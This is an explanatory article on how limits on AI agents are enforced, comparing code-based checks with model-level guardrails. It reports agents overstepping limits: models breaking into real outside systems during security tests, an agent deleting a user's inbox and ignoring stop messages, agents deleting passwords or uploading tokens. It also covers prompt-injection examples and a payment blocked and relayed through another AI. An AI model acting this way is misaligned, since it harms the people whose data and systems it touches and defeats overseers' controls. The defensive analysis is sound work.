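# Limits enforced in code, guardrails in the model, and blocked actions carried out through another AI system

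## How an AI agent acts, and where a restriction can be placed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change something outside the conversation. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, but an agent with an e-mail account can also send it, and one with access to a bank account can pay the supplier. People use agents to write software, book travel, sort mail and buy things, often without watching each step. Owners therefore want limits on which files an agent may delete, whom it may write to and how much it may spend.

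A limit on an AI agent takes one of two forms. A hard limit is a restriction that code outside the model enforces, with the same result for the same request and context. A model-level guardrail depends on how a model behaves, whether through its training, its written instructions, or the judgement of a second model that reviews the first. For example, a payment card that declines every charge above $500 is a hard limit, while an instruction telling the agent not to spend more than $500 is a model-level guardrail.

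### From a request to a payment

A hypothetical company has an AI office assistant that reads the invoices arriving by e-mail and may pay them, up to $500. The company's outside bookkeeping firm runs another AI assistant. That assistant handles rent and payroll, so it has a separate login at the company's bank and may pay far larger bills. The two assistants can exchange messages.

One morning the office manager asks the office assistant to pay the firm that repaired the printer. The model cannot do this by itself. It takes in text and produces text, and as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The acting is the job of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, count a model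 as an agent only once such software surrounds it, because the model alone has no lasting memory, no tools and no loop that keeps it working. The payment then goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt, the full text that the model receives. It contains the company's standing instructions, a list of tools with the inputs each one takes, and the manager's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. Here the operation is a mailbox search and the argument is the repair firm's name.
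3. The harness runs the search, adds the invoice to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The model produces another tool call: pay $180 to the account on the invoice.
5. The harness compares this call with its rules. If the call passes, the harness sends it to the payment service with a credential, a secret or token that shows the service whose authority the request carries.
6. The payment service checks the credential and its own limits, moves the money and returns a confirmation. The model writes a short message to the manager, and the loop ends.

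*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers rather than the customer's machines. The customer's software usually receives the result after the operation has run, so a check in the customer's code would come too late to block it.

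The credential in step 5 can show the payment service that a request comes from the office assistant, but not whether the manager asked for the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether this caller may do this particular thing. The simplest credential is a fixed key, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who holds it. More elaborate tokens list the allowed operations, such as sending e-mail, but usually don't specify the recipient or the task.

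### The places for a restriction

The company could put its $500 rule at any of six points along this path.

| Place | The $500 rule at this place | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model to respect spending limits | The model |
| Written instructions | The prompt contains the sentence "Pay no invoice above $500" | The model |
| Reviewing model | A second model examines each proposed payment and approves or blocks it | The second model |
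| Harness | Code compares the amount in the tool call with 500 before running it | The operator's code |
| Operating system or network | The agent's programs can connect to the capped payment service and to no other | The operating system or network filter |
| Service that owns the resource | The bank or card issuer declines any charge above $500 | The service's code |

The top three rows are model-level guardrails. The bottom three can be hard limits, provided that no payment can go around the check.

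A written instruction can be mistaken for a rule of the harness, since both may contain the same words. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but don't change what the software allows. According to Bolin, the Codex harness writes a description of its sandbox into the prompt. A sandbox is a boundary that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The description helps the model avoid attempts that would fail, but deleting it would not loosen the sandbox. Bolin adds that this sandbox covers only the tool that Codex itself supplies for running commands, so tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

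The reviewing model is harder to classify because it is separate from the agent and can stop an action before it happens, but it is still a model-level guardrail, since its verdict depends on a model's reading of what the user wanted. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. The designers left out the prose so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, new sessions on most of the company's paid plans would start with the reviewer on. Fixed permission rules still run before the reviewer, except those so broad that they would let almost any command skip the review.

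An operator can restrict a tool inside the harness in two ways: leave it off the list that the model receives, or keep it on the list and refuse particular uses. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a guide to the company's command-line agent, describes both. Refusing particular uses works well for a payment tool, where the amount is a number in a labelled field. It works badly for a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because such a command can do anything that the user's account can do, and a rule that matches the wording of a command misses the same operation when it is worded differently. Anthropic therefore tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around a program, and recommends the sandbox instead.

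UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce restrictions on an agent to two questions: what can it access, and when must it ask for approval? Gertler and colleagues explain why neither kind of restriction can replace the other. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy files the sandbox lets it edit, and approval rules cannot contain a program that has already escaped its sandbox.

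A model's surroundings can greatly affect how it acts. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal security evaluations and compromised outside systems. OpenAI then developed a test of a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's preliminary finding that the measured tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in a production harness with production instructions. Because the harness and instructions changed together, the result does not separate the effect of the code from the effect of the text.

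The last place on the path where a restriction can be placed is the service itself. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards that a business can give to an agent, with a cap per charge or per period and a list of permitted kinds of shop. The business can also approve or decline each charge. Before the money moves, Stripe sends the amount and the seller's name to the business's software. If the software doesn't respond in time (two seconds by default), the card's standing rules apply. The cap holds even if the harness has a fault, because the harness plays no part in enforcing it.

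Surapani and colleagues point out that a check close to the model has more information about the task, but less power to enforce a limit, than a check close to the resource. In their thought experiment, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to send salary data to an outside address. If a check at the e-mail service has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the harness can have the whole history, including the fact that the request came from an invitation and not from the user, but it can't stop a message that takes another route to the mail service. In the printer invoice example, likewise, the harness has a record of the manager's request, while the bank receives only a payee, an amount and a credential.

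### Permission and assigned scope

Permission is what the software will let an agent do directly. Assigned scope is what somebody has asked or authorised the agent to do, and it is often much narrower. Similarly, an employee asked only to fetch a box from one room may have a key that opens every room on the corridor.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a paper on agents that share infrastructure, uses P for the set of actions that the platform permits and D for the set that the agent's assignment covers. A violation is any action in P but outside D that changes the state of the system. Permissions are coarse and change slowly, while assignments are fine-grained and can change by the hour, so the paper does not treat the gap between the two sets as a configuration error. Human organisations have the same gap and manage it through process. An employee may have the key to a room they have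 no reason to enter, but they know not to go in, and a colleague would ask questions if they did.

In the invoice example, the manager asked for a payment of $180, but the software permits anything up to $500. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out about a similar case that a $500 limit does not mean an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. Ordinary access tokens can permit transfers in general, but they cannot limit permission to a transfer of $100 to one named person.

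Agents can go beyond what the user authorised even when no one is attacking them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) counts an action as out of scope if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and the action changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive places. In one of the paper's scenarios, the user asks for a clean-up of a folder with five files. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five, including the only copy of a set of production passwords. The automatic check for task success still passed because the unwanted files were gone. An agent can also overstep by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks through bank activity to help with a trip budget. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role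 with full administrative control, and the reviewing model blocked the action.

Whether an agent stays within the scope of its task depends heavily on whether someone has written that scope down. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorised scope, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The survey takes this to mean that the agent was following the statement rather than working out the bounds of the task for itself. The result covers only one product on one benchmark, but people rarely state such limits when they use assistants. An office manager making a request about a printer, for example, is unlikely to add "and pay nobody else".

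### What "no more than $500" restricts

The company's rule, "It may not pay more than $500", could limit a single call, the total paid over time, or an outcome, and each reading needs a different check.

A limit on each call is the simplest to enforce, because the code only compares two numbers and doesn't need to track earlier calls. But it also allows ten payments of $400 in an afternoon, because each one is within the limit. That may be acceptable to an owner who is worried about a single mistyped amount.

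Software that limits total loss has to keep a running sum, and someone has to decide which period and accounts the sum covers. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes limits that can apply to each charge or to a period such as a week or a month, and to one card or to all of a holder's cards. Where limits overlap, the strictest applies. If the owner sets no limit for a new card, it gets one of $500 per day. The running total can lag behind actual spending by up to 30 seconds, and tips or fees that a seller adds later can push spending past the limit. Even the service that owns the resource therefore can't enforce a $500 daily limit exactly, though it comes close.

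Neither version records what the payment is for. The Agent Payments Protocol, a specification for purchases by agents, addresses this with two kinds of signed authorization. An open mandate sets constraints, such as a budget, within which the agent may complete a purchase on its own. A closed mandate covers a specific amount for one finalised purchase. It permits little more than the agent's assigned task requires, but each purchase needs a separate authorization.

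The remaining reading restricts the outcome, so that no bill above $500 is paid from the company's account unless a person has approved it. Many managers would say that they meant this. Suppose an invoice for $1,800 arrives and the harness blocks the payment, which the card would also have declined. If the office assistant then passes the invoice to the bookkeeper's assistant, which pays it under its own permission, the $1,800 is spent even though both checks worked as designed. To restrict the outcome, the company would need a check on the bank account itself, or on everyone and everything that can pay from it.

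## Hard limits: what code outside the model can guarantee

A hard limit is supposed to hold whatever the model outputs. This requires a defined set of restricted actions, such as payments from one bank account, and a rule in code that returns "allow" or "deny" based on the request and on facts the agent cannot alter, such as the date or the sum already spent. The system must also block every action in the set unless the rule has returned "allow". Otherwise, the agent could bypass even a perfect rule by making the payment another way.

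### The reference monitor

These requirements are older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers to be shared by people with different security clearances. The danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run programs on the machine that held the secrets. Commercial systems had controls, but their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental. Every known team that had tried to break into such a system had succeeded, and Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would not show that a system was secure.

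The remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks every request for access. Programs cannot bypass it or tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Like the user of 1972, an AI agent composes its own requests, and nobody can list them all in advance. An agent can make a bad request without being malicious, and a reference monitor applies the same rules to a payment whether the model misread an invoice or followed instructions that an attacker had planted in one.

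Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for such mechanisms. The most important for agents is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Another principle is to refuse by default and define the conditions for access, because a list of forbidden things will always miss some. A third is to keep the mechanism small. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake that opens an improper path doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try such paths. The office manager will complain the same morning if a payment check wrongly blocks the printer invoice, but nobody may notice for years if it wrongly lets a payment through. Somebody therefore has to inspect the code line by line, which is only practical when there is little of it.

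A monitor of this kind cannot enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out what a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program run and stop it before a violation. It can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and nothing that happens later can put it right. A monitor can enforce "Never pay more than $500 in a week" by stopping the payment that would exceed the limit. It cannot enforce "Every genuine invoice gets paid eventually", because an unpaid invoice could still be paid later, and stopping the agent would not pay it. It also cannot enforce a rule that the assistant's e-mails must reveal nothing about salaries. Checking whether an e-mail depends on the salary file requires comparing it with what the assistant would have written if the file had been different, and a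 monitor observes only one run.

### The guarantee and its premises

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) base a theorem about language-model agents on the reference monitor. Their design uses a finite list of action types with typed parameters. For example, an amount must be a number. A function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. The model proposes an action from the list, and a checker that contains no language model evaluates σ. If the result is allow, a trusted adapter builds the real tool call and runs it.

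The theorem assumes that the checker is deterministic, contains no language model, implements σ correctly and mediates every action. Under these assumptions, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to run if it is missing from the list or if σ(action, parameters, context) = deny. This is because only the adapter can run an action, it does so only after the checker allows it, and the model's output affects σ only through the action and parameters it proposes. A persuasive argument for paying an $1,800 invoice therefore has no effect on σ, which compares the amount with the $500 limit.

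The conclusion follows almost directly from the premises, so the theorem is worth as much as the premises are in a given system. For the $500 rule, they come to this:

| Premise | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same payment, with the same sum already spent, always gets the same verdict | The verdict depends on how a model reads the invoice |
| Outside the model | The agent cannot edit the rule, choose which rule applies or change the recorded total | The agent can write to the file that holds the rule |
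| Correctly written | The code denies every payment that the policy forbids | The code ignores the currency and treats 450 pounds as 450 dollars |
| Unavoidable | Every payment from the account goes through the check | A second route to the bank has no check |

Even when all four hold, the guarantee covers authorisation, not the model's behaviour. Bhattarai and Vu note that a user with permission to send e-mail can still send harmful e-mail. Likewise, the office assistant could pay a forged bill for $499, pay the right firm twice, or tell the manager that it had paid when it hadn't. None of this would contradict the theorem. The company gets a valuable upper bound on each payment, but no guarantee that the assistant will do its job reliably.

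Bhattarai and Vu propose criteria for an experiment but do not report one: no forbidden call runs, the check wrongly blocks fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, and the agent's task success rate drops by less than 10%. Other researchers have built systems that can be evaluated against these criteria.

### Checking the printer payment

A comparison with 500 would let the office assistant pay $180 to anyone at all. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a stricter system built around capabilities. A capability here is a permission for one task. It specifies the tool, where each sensitive argument may come from, and how many times the agent may use it. With a capability for the printer invoice, code could check the proposed payment as follows:

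1. The operation: the call is a payment, and the manager asked for a payment. If the manager had only wanted a summary of the month's invoices, the code would deny the call at this point.
2. The recipient: the payee must be the repair firm that the manager named.
3. The origin of the recipient's details: the manager gave no account number, so the agent has to find one. The capability can require the account number to match the one on the invoice that the mailbox search returned in this session. A number from some other e-mail fails, and if no search has run, the code denies the call.
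4. The sum: $180 must equal the total on the invoice and must not exceed $500.
5. The running budget: the capability covers one payment, and the $180 must also fit into what remains of any weekly allowance. The code reserves the money before it sends the payment, so that two calls made at the same moment cannot both spend it. If the payment service does not answer, the reservation stays in place until somebody finds out whether the money moved.

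A list of permitted tools restricts which tools an agent can use, but not how it uses them. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An attacker has planted instructions in other material the agent reads, directing it to send the $100 to a different account. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. Both payments use the same tool and amount, so a rule that permits the payment tool by name allows both.

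Other systems also have rules about arguments. Each rule in *Progent* (2025) allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the tool's arguments, and can specify what happens after a refusal. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec as a similar layer, with customisable specifications of what an agent may do, may not do, or may do only under certain conditions.

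Li and colleagues measured how much a permission by name lets through. They collected 551 proposed actions from two benchmarks, labelled 285 of them unauthorised, and then narrowed the permission in steps. The table gives the share of unauthorised actions that still passed.

| What the permission specifies | AgentDojo, banking tasks | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.29% | 89.05% |
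| Also the source of sensitive arguments | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 0.00% |

No legitimate proposal failed at any step. The size of each drop is weak evidence of each check's value, because the researchers deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls to the test set. Another of their experiments gives better evidence about checks on arguments. With the full system, attacks on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 5.1% of cases. Without the checks on sensitive arguments, they succeeded in 24.0%.

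All five unauthorised proposals that passed every check came from a single task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Code can establish where a value came from, but it can't establish that somebody has deceived the user. The invoice example has the same weakness. If an attacker sends a convincing invoice in the repair firm's name, the account number on it comes from the place the rule requires. Liao and colleagues' system lets information from an approved source fill in a recipient or an amount, but they state that its guarantee assumes the information is authentic.

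A tool call can also use an argument from an approved source to do something nobody requested. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) deals with a related problem by having code repeat the agent's choice. If the manager asks the agent to pay the firm's most recent invoice, the code can independently find that invoice in the mailbox listing and deny the call unless the agent has picked the same one.

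TraceGrant also checks each action after it runs. It compares the call that ran with the call it had authorised, and it accepts a claim that the task is finished only when the tool's results support it. That would catch an assistant that reports a payment it never made. No attack succeeded in 949 attack cases in AgentDojo and 400 in Agent Security Bench, and the agents still completed 77% and 83% of the users' tasks, respectively, while under attack.

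### Rules and facts that come from a model

Each task needs its own capability, and a company that handles hundreds of requests a day will not write them all by hand. ToolFence therefore uses a language model to turn the user's request into capabilities. That model receives only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, never the incoming mail, so an attacker who controls an e-mail cannot use it to give the model instructions. When the agent needs a step that the capabilities don't cover, another model reviews the proposed step and may grant a new capability. Fixed code then enforces the capabilities that the models have granted.

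ToolFence combines a hard limit with a model-level guardrail. When Li and colleagues removed the reviewing model, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with it (4.8% against 5.1%), but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3% and below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. On a benchmark of attacks spread over many steps, ToolFence reduced the success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% with the model Qwen3-Max. Li and colleagues trace some of the failures to the reviewer, which approved overly broad permissions because the attacker had made a harmful step look necessary. In such cases, the code worked correctly but enforced a permission that the reviewer should not have granted.

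The *Progent* system requires approval before a change to its rules can expand what the agent may do, according to the 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower job. Each proposed action is described in a form with a limited set of possible answers. Code fills in facts such as whether the action sends something out, and a language model fills in those that require reading, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A set of rules then produces a verdict, which is always the same for the same answers. Before deployment, a program called Z3 searches for any combination of answers that would make the rules violate a stated safety condition. If it finds none, this proves that the rules satisfy that condition for every possible combination. The proof doesn't cover the step in which a model reads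 an e-mail and fills in the form, so if the model marks an attacker's account number as trusted, the rules will treat it as trusted.

In tests the arrangement stopped nearly every attack, but how much it reduced task completion depended on the type of task. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 76.7% of tasks without any defence and 60.0% with ActGov, while the success rate of attacks fell from 8.6% to 0.7%. With *Progent*, they completed only 21.7% of tasks, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, where tasks are more structured, agents completed more tasks with *Progent* (81.6%) than with ActGov (75.5%), but 0.8% of attacks succeeded against *Progent* and none against ActGov.

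ActGov's rules also depend on the examples used to build them. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to the tasks in AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 10.0% of their tasks. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default has this effect when the rules don't cover most of the work.

### A boundary that covers requests and replies

All of these systems concentrate on what an agent sends out. But a reply can also do damage, since it may contain a secret that the agent then passes on or an instruction that changes its next step. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a boundary that covers both what an agent sends and what it receives. Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version that they released, while their employer, Redpanda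 Data, uses a fuller version in production.

The boundary is a program between the agent and the service. A component called a connector translates each call into an operation, a resource, records and fields, so that rules can refer to them. The data's owner writes the rules that set the maximum permissions. Whoever runs a particular agent can add rules, but only to remove permissions. The program then denies the call, holds it for a person to decide, or permits it. It can also narrow a permitted call, such as by restricting a search to one project. It removes protected fields from the reply before the model receives it.

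Several details of the design help satisfy the theorem's premises. The credential for the service stays behind the boundary, so the agent has no key it could use to bypass the boundary. The platform supplies the agent's identity separately from the call, so an agent cannot pose as another with looser rules. A call that matches no permission fails. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under such conditions, the order of the rules does not matter and adding a restriction never expands what the agent can do.

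The experiment used 71 custom tasks on simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the tasks in various configurations, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and the same agents with the boundary added.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and boundary |
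|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completed a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Either of these, or a protected value in the answer | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the task requested | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed allowed work without a violation | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The figures in the top three rows come from recorded calls and changes, while a language model judged whether the work was done. The prompt rules mostly changed the agents' final answers. Protected values appeared in 27.5% of those answers without the rules and in 3.7% with them, but the data still reached the model about as often. A reviewing model that read the agents' messages also came too late, because the tools had already returned the data or made the change.

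Because some scenarios had many more tasks than others, Millstone and colleagues also compared matched tasks and gave each scenario equal weight. In this comparison, the boundary reduced violations by 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 55) and increased safely completed work by 22 points (10 to 35). Both effects are smaller than the raw rates suggest, but neither interval includes zero.

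Part of the fall in requested work from 79.1% to 60.9% was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks included a request that the policy denied or held for approval. The researchers had also chosen tasks in which the policy should intervene. Only five should have passed unchanged, and the agents succeeded on those 90% of the time. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often such a boundary would interfere with ordinary office work.

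The experiment also accidentally tested the premise that the code is correctly written. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated service, a small simulation the researchers had written themselves, mishandled the searches that the boundary had narrowed. In 65 of them, it returned results from a broader search than the policy allowed, even though the rules and the proof about them were sound. Leaving these trials out hardly changes the averages, but they show that a hard limit on data depends on the service's code as well as on the check.

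Some disclosures involved no fault. In four of 1,065 trials with the boundary, an agent's answer contained a protected e-mail address that had never reached the model. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the usual form of the company's addresses. In another trial, an agent learned something about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches, all of which were permitted. According to Schneider's analysis, a monitor cannot catch this kind of leak, because the secret influenced the replies without appearing in any of them.

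Millstone and colleagues designed, but did not test, a limit on a running total, the kind that would matter most to the invoice assistant. They specified that it needs a trustworthy record of past actions in a fixed order and must make decisions one at a time.

### When the boundary is missing

All these results assume that the agent's actions go through the check. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, which showed what can happen when actions don't go through it.

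Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, gives the first account. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a machine set up for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. Three models got into the systems of three organisations, and in the worst case one reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

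Anthropic found the incidents only because it went through 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of their isolation that month. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything either. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the original search had missed. It had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about unwanted paths applies here, because the exercises ran normally with the connection open and no error message would have revealed that it was open.

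The "no internet access" limit was only a sentence in a prompt, though the people running the tests thought it was a hard limit. The barrier it described did not exist, so the models had no check to defeat on the path they took. In OpenAI's case, the test environment did have a barrier, and the models got through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. An operator who wants to prevent both kinds of failure has to confirm that the barrier is in place and look for flaws in it.

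With no barrier, the outcome depended on each model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

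In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. In its later assessment, it withdrew that reading and found two faults in the models: they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also concluded that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own case, and it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate.

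Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside firms' security tests of unreleased models while it made changes, and paused its own for a shorter time. By default, a test environment may now connect only to the model, and the outside firms must verify this before every evaluation. They must also let the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

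Other changes rely on models. Prompts must state which systems are off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim that may be false. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier checks for attempts to leave the environment and can block an action before it runs. These measures matter most when a test requires a connection. In a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so isolation could not be used as a safeguard.

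Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests for similar problems. In tests that used its own sandbox, it found no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside systems. It did find various configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

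## Model-level guardrails: how they work and how often they fail

In Anthropic's security tests, the models' own behaviour was the only safeguard left. Such a model-level guardrail can be a trained disposition, an instruction in the prompt, or a check by a second model. None of these gives the same result every time, so an operator needs to know how often and in what situations each one fails.

### How each form produces a refusal

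A language model produces text piece by piece. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Tool calls are also text, so when the office assistant "refuses" to pay an $1,800 invoice, it has produced a sentence such as "This is above my limit" where it could have produced a payment call. Training and instructions change the odds between those two outputs.

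Training changes the model itself. The developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts its internal numbers to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. The effect is present in every later conversation, whatever the prompt contains. Because the developer trains one model for all its customers, training can make the model careful with other people's money in general but can't teach it one company's $500 rule.

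A written instruction such as "Pay no invoice above $500" makes the model less likely to pay a larger invoice in that conversation. The model computes its next words from the instruction, the manager's request, and the invoice together. The instruction works because the developer trained the model to follow instructions, and it works only while it is in the prompt.

A reviewing model acts after the assistant has produced the call to pay $1,800. The harness holds the call while the reviewing model reads it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting many files at once. If the verdict is "block", ordinary code stops the call. That last step is as dependable as any other code, but the classifier can block a safe call or allow a harmful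 one.

### When the instruction drops out of the context

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task approaches this limit, the harness has a model write a summary, discards the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary necessarily omits some information, sometimes including a rule the model was given.

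Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, believes this happened to her in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, which the developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, ended "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and Yue wrote that its size triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting mail. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an international record of AI incidents,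 puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails.

Yue herself attributed the ignored rule to compaction. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That answer seems to contradict her explanation, but her question had just restated the rule, and a model can produce such an apology whether or not the rule was in its prompt when it acted. Compaction is a poor explanation for the ignored stop messages, since those were new. Like the original rule, they were only text, and could work only if the harness delivered them in time and the model complied. Yue had asked for suggestions, so a login that could read mail but not delete it would have been enough for the task, and it would have saved the inbox whichever explanation is right.

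In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete e-mails, and the user had told it not to act without permission. After about 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), the harness compacted the conversation, and a scripted message such as "continue" restarted the agent. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted mail without approval afterwards.

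The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost the rule (37%). When the researchers had the user repeat the rule right after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore explains much of the failure, but repeating it did not fully restore the earlier behaviour. In one session, the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, which would push the agent towards deletion even with the rule present.

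In wider tests, Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Retention rose above 90% when they had separate software extract the rules and append them to each summary.

Most of the models in those tests were small or open-weight. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones on long programming tasks with three rules: do not copy the reference program, do not use the internet, and write original code. The harness explicitly told the model to keep constraints in its summary. GPT-5.3-Codex still omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The loss grows over a long run because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a dropped rule. Across the models, the first summary omitted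 about one rule and the tenth about two.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also reread its own files to find out what it is building, but those files usually don't contain the user's prohibitions.

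Trained dispositions hold up better than rules stated only in the prompt. In 1,323 runs with seven models, *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction raised violations from 0% to 30%. The increase was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for hard safety norms. The likely reason is that training supports the safety norms even when the prompt doesn't mention them, which it does not do for the $500 limit.

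### Misreading, competing goals and hostile text

An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that it can still see. In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work in a shared code store). Graders can also disagree about the right reading. In one test, a performer asked an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human grader judged that this went beyond the request, but a model grader disagreed.

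In other cases the model has read the rule correctly but breaks it to complete the task. The goal and the limit are both text in the prompt that affects how likely the model is to take an action, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the limit when the two conflict. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, agents began to break the rules before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the prompt. Anthropic's log includes an agent that tried to run changes on a live database and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The company attributes both to overeagerness.

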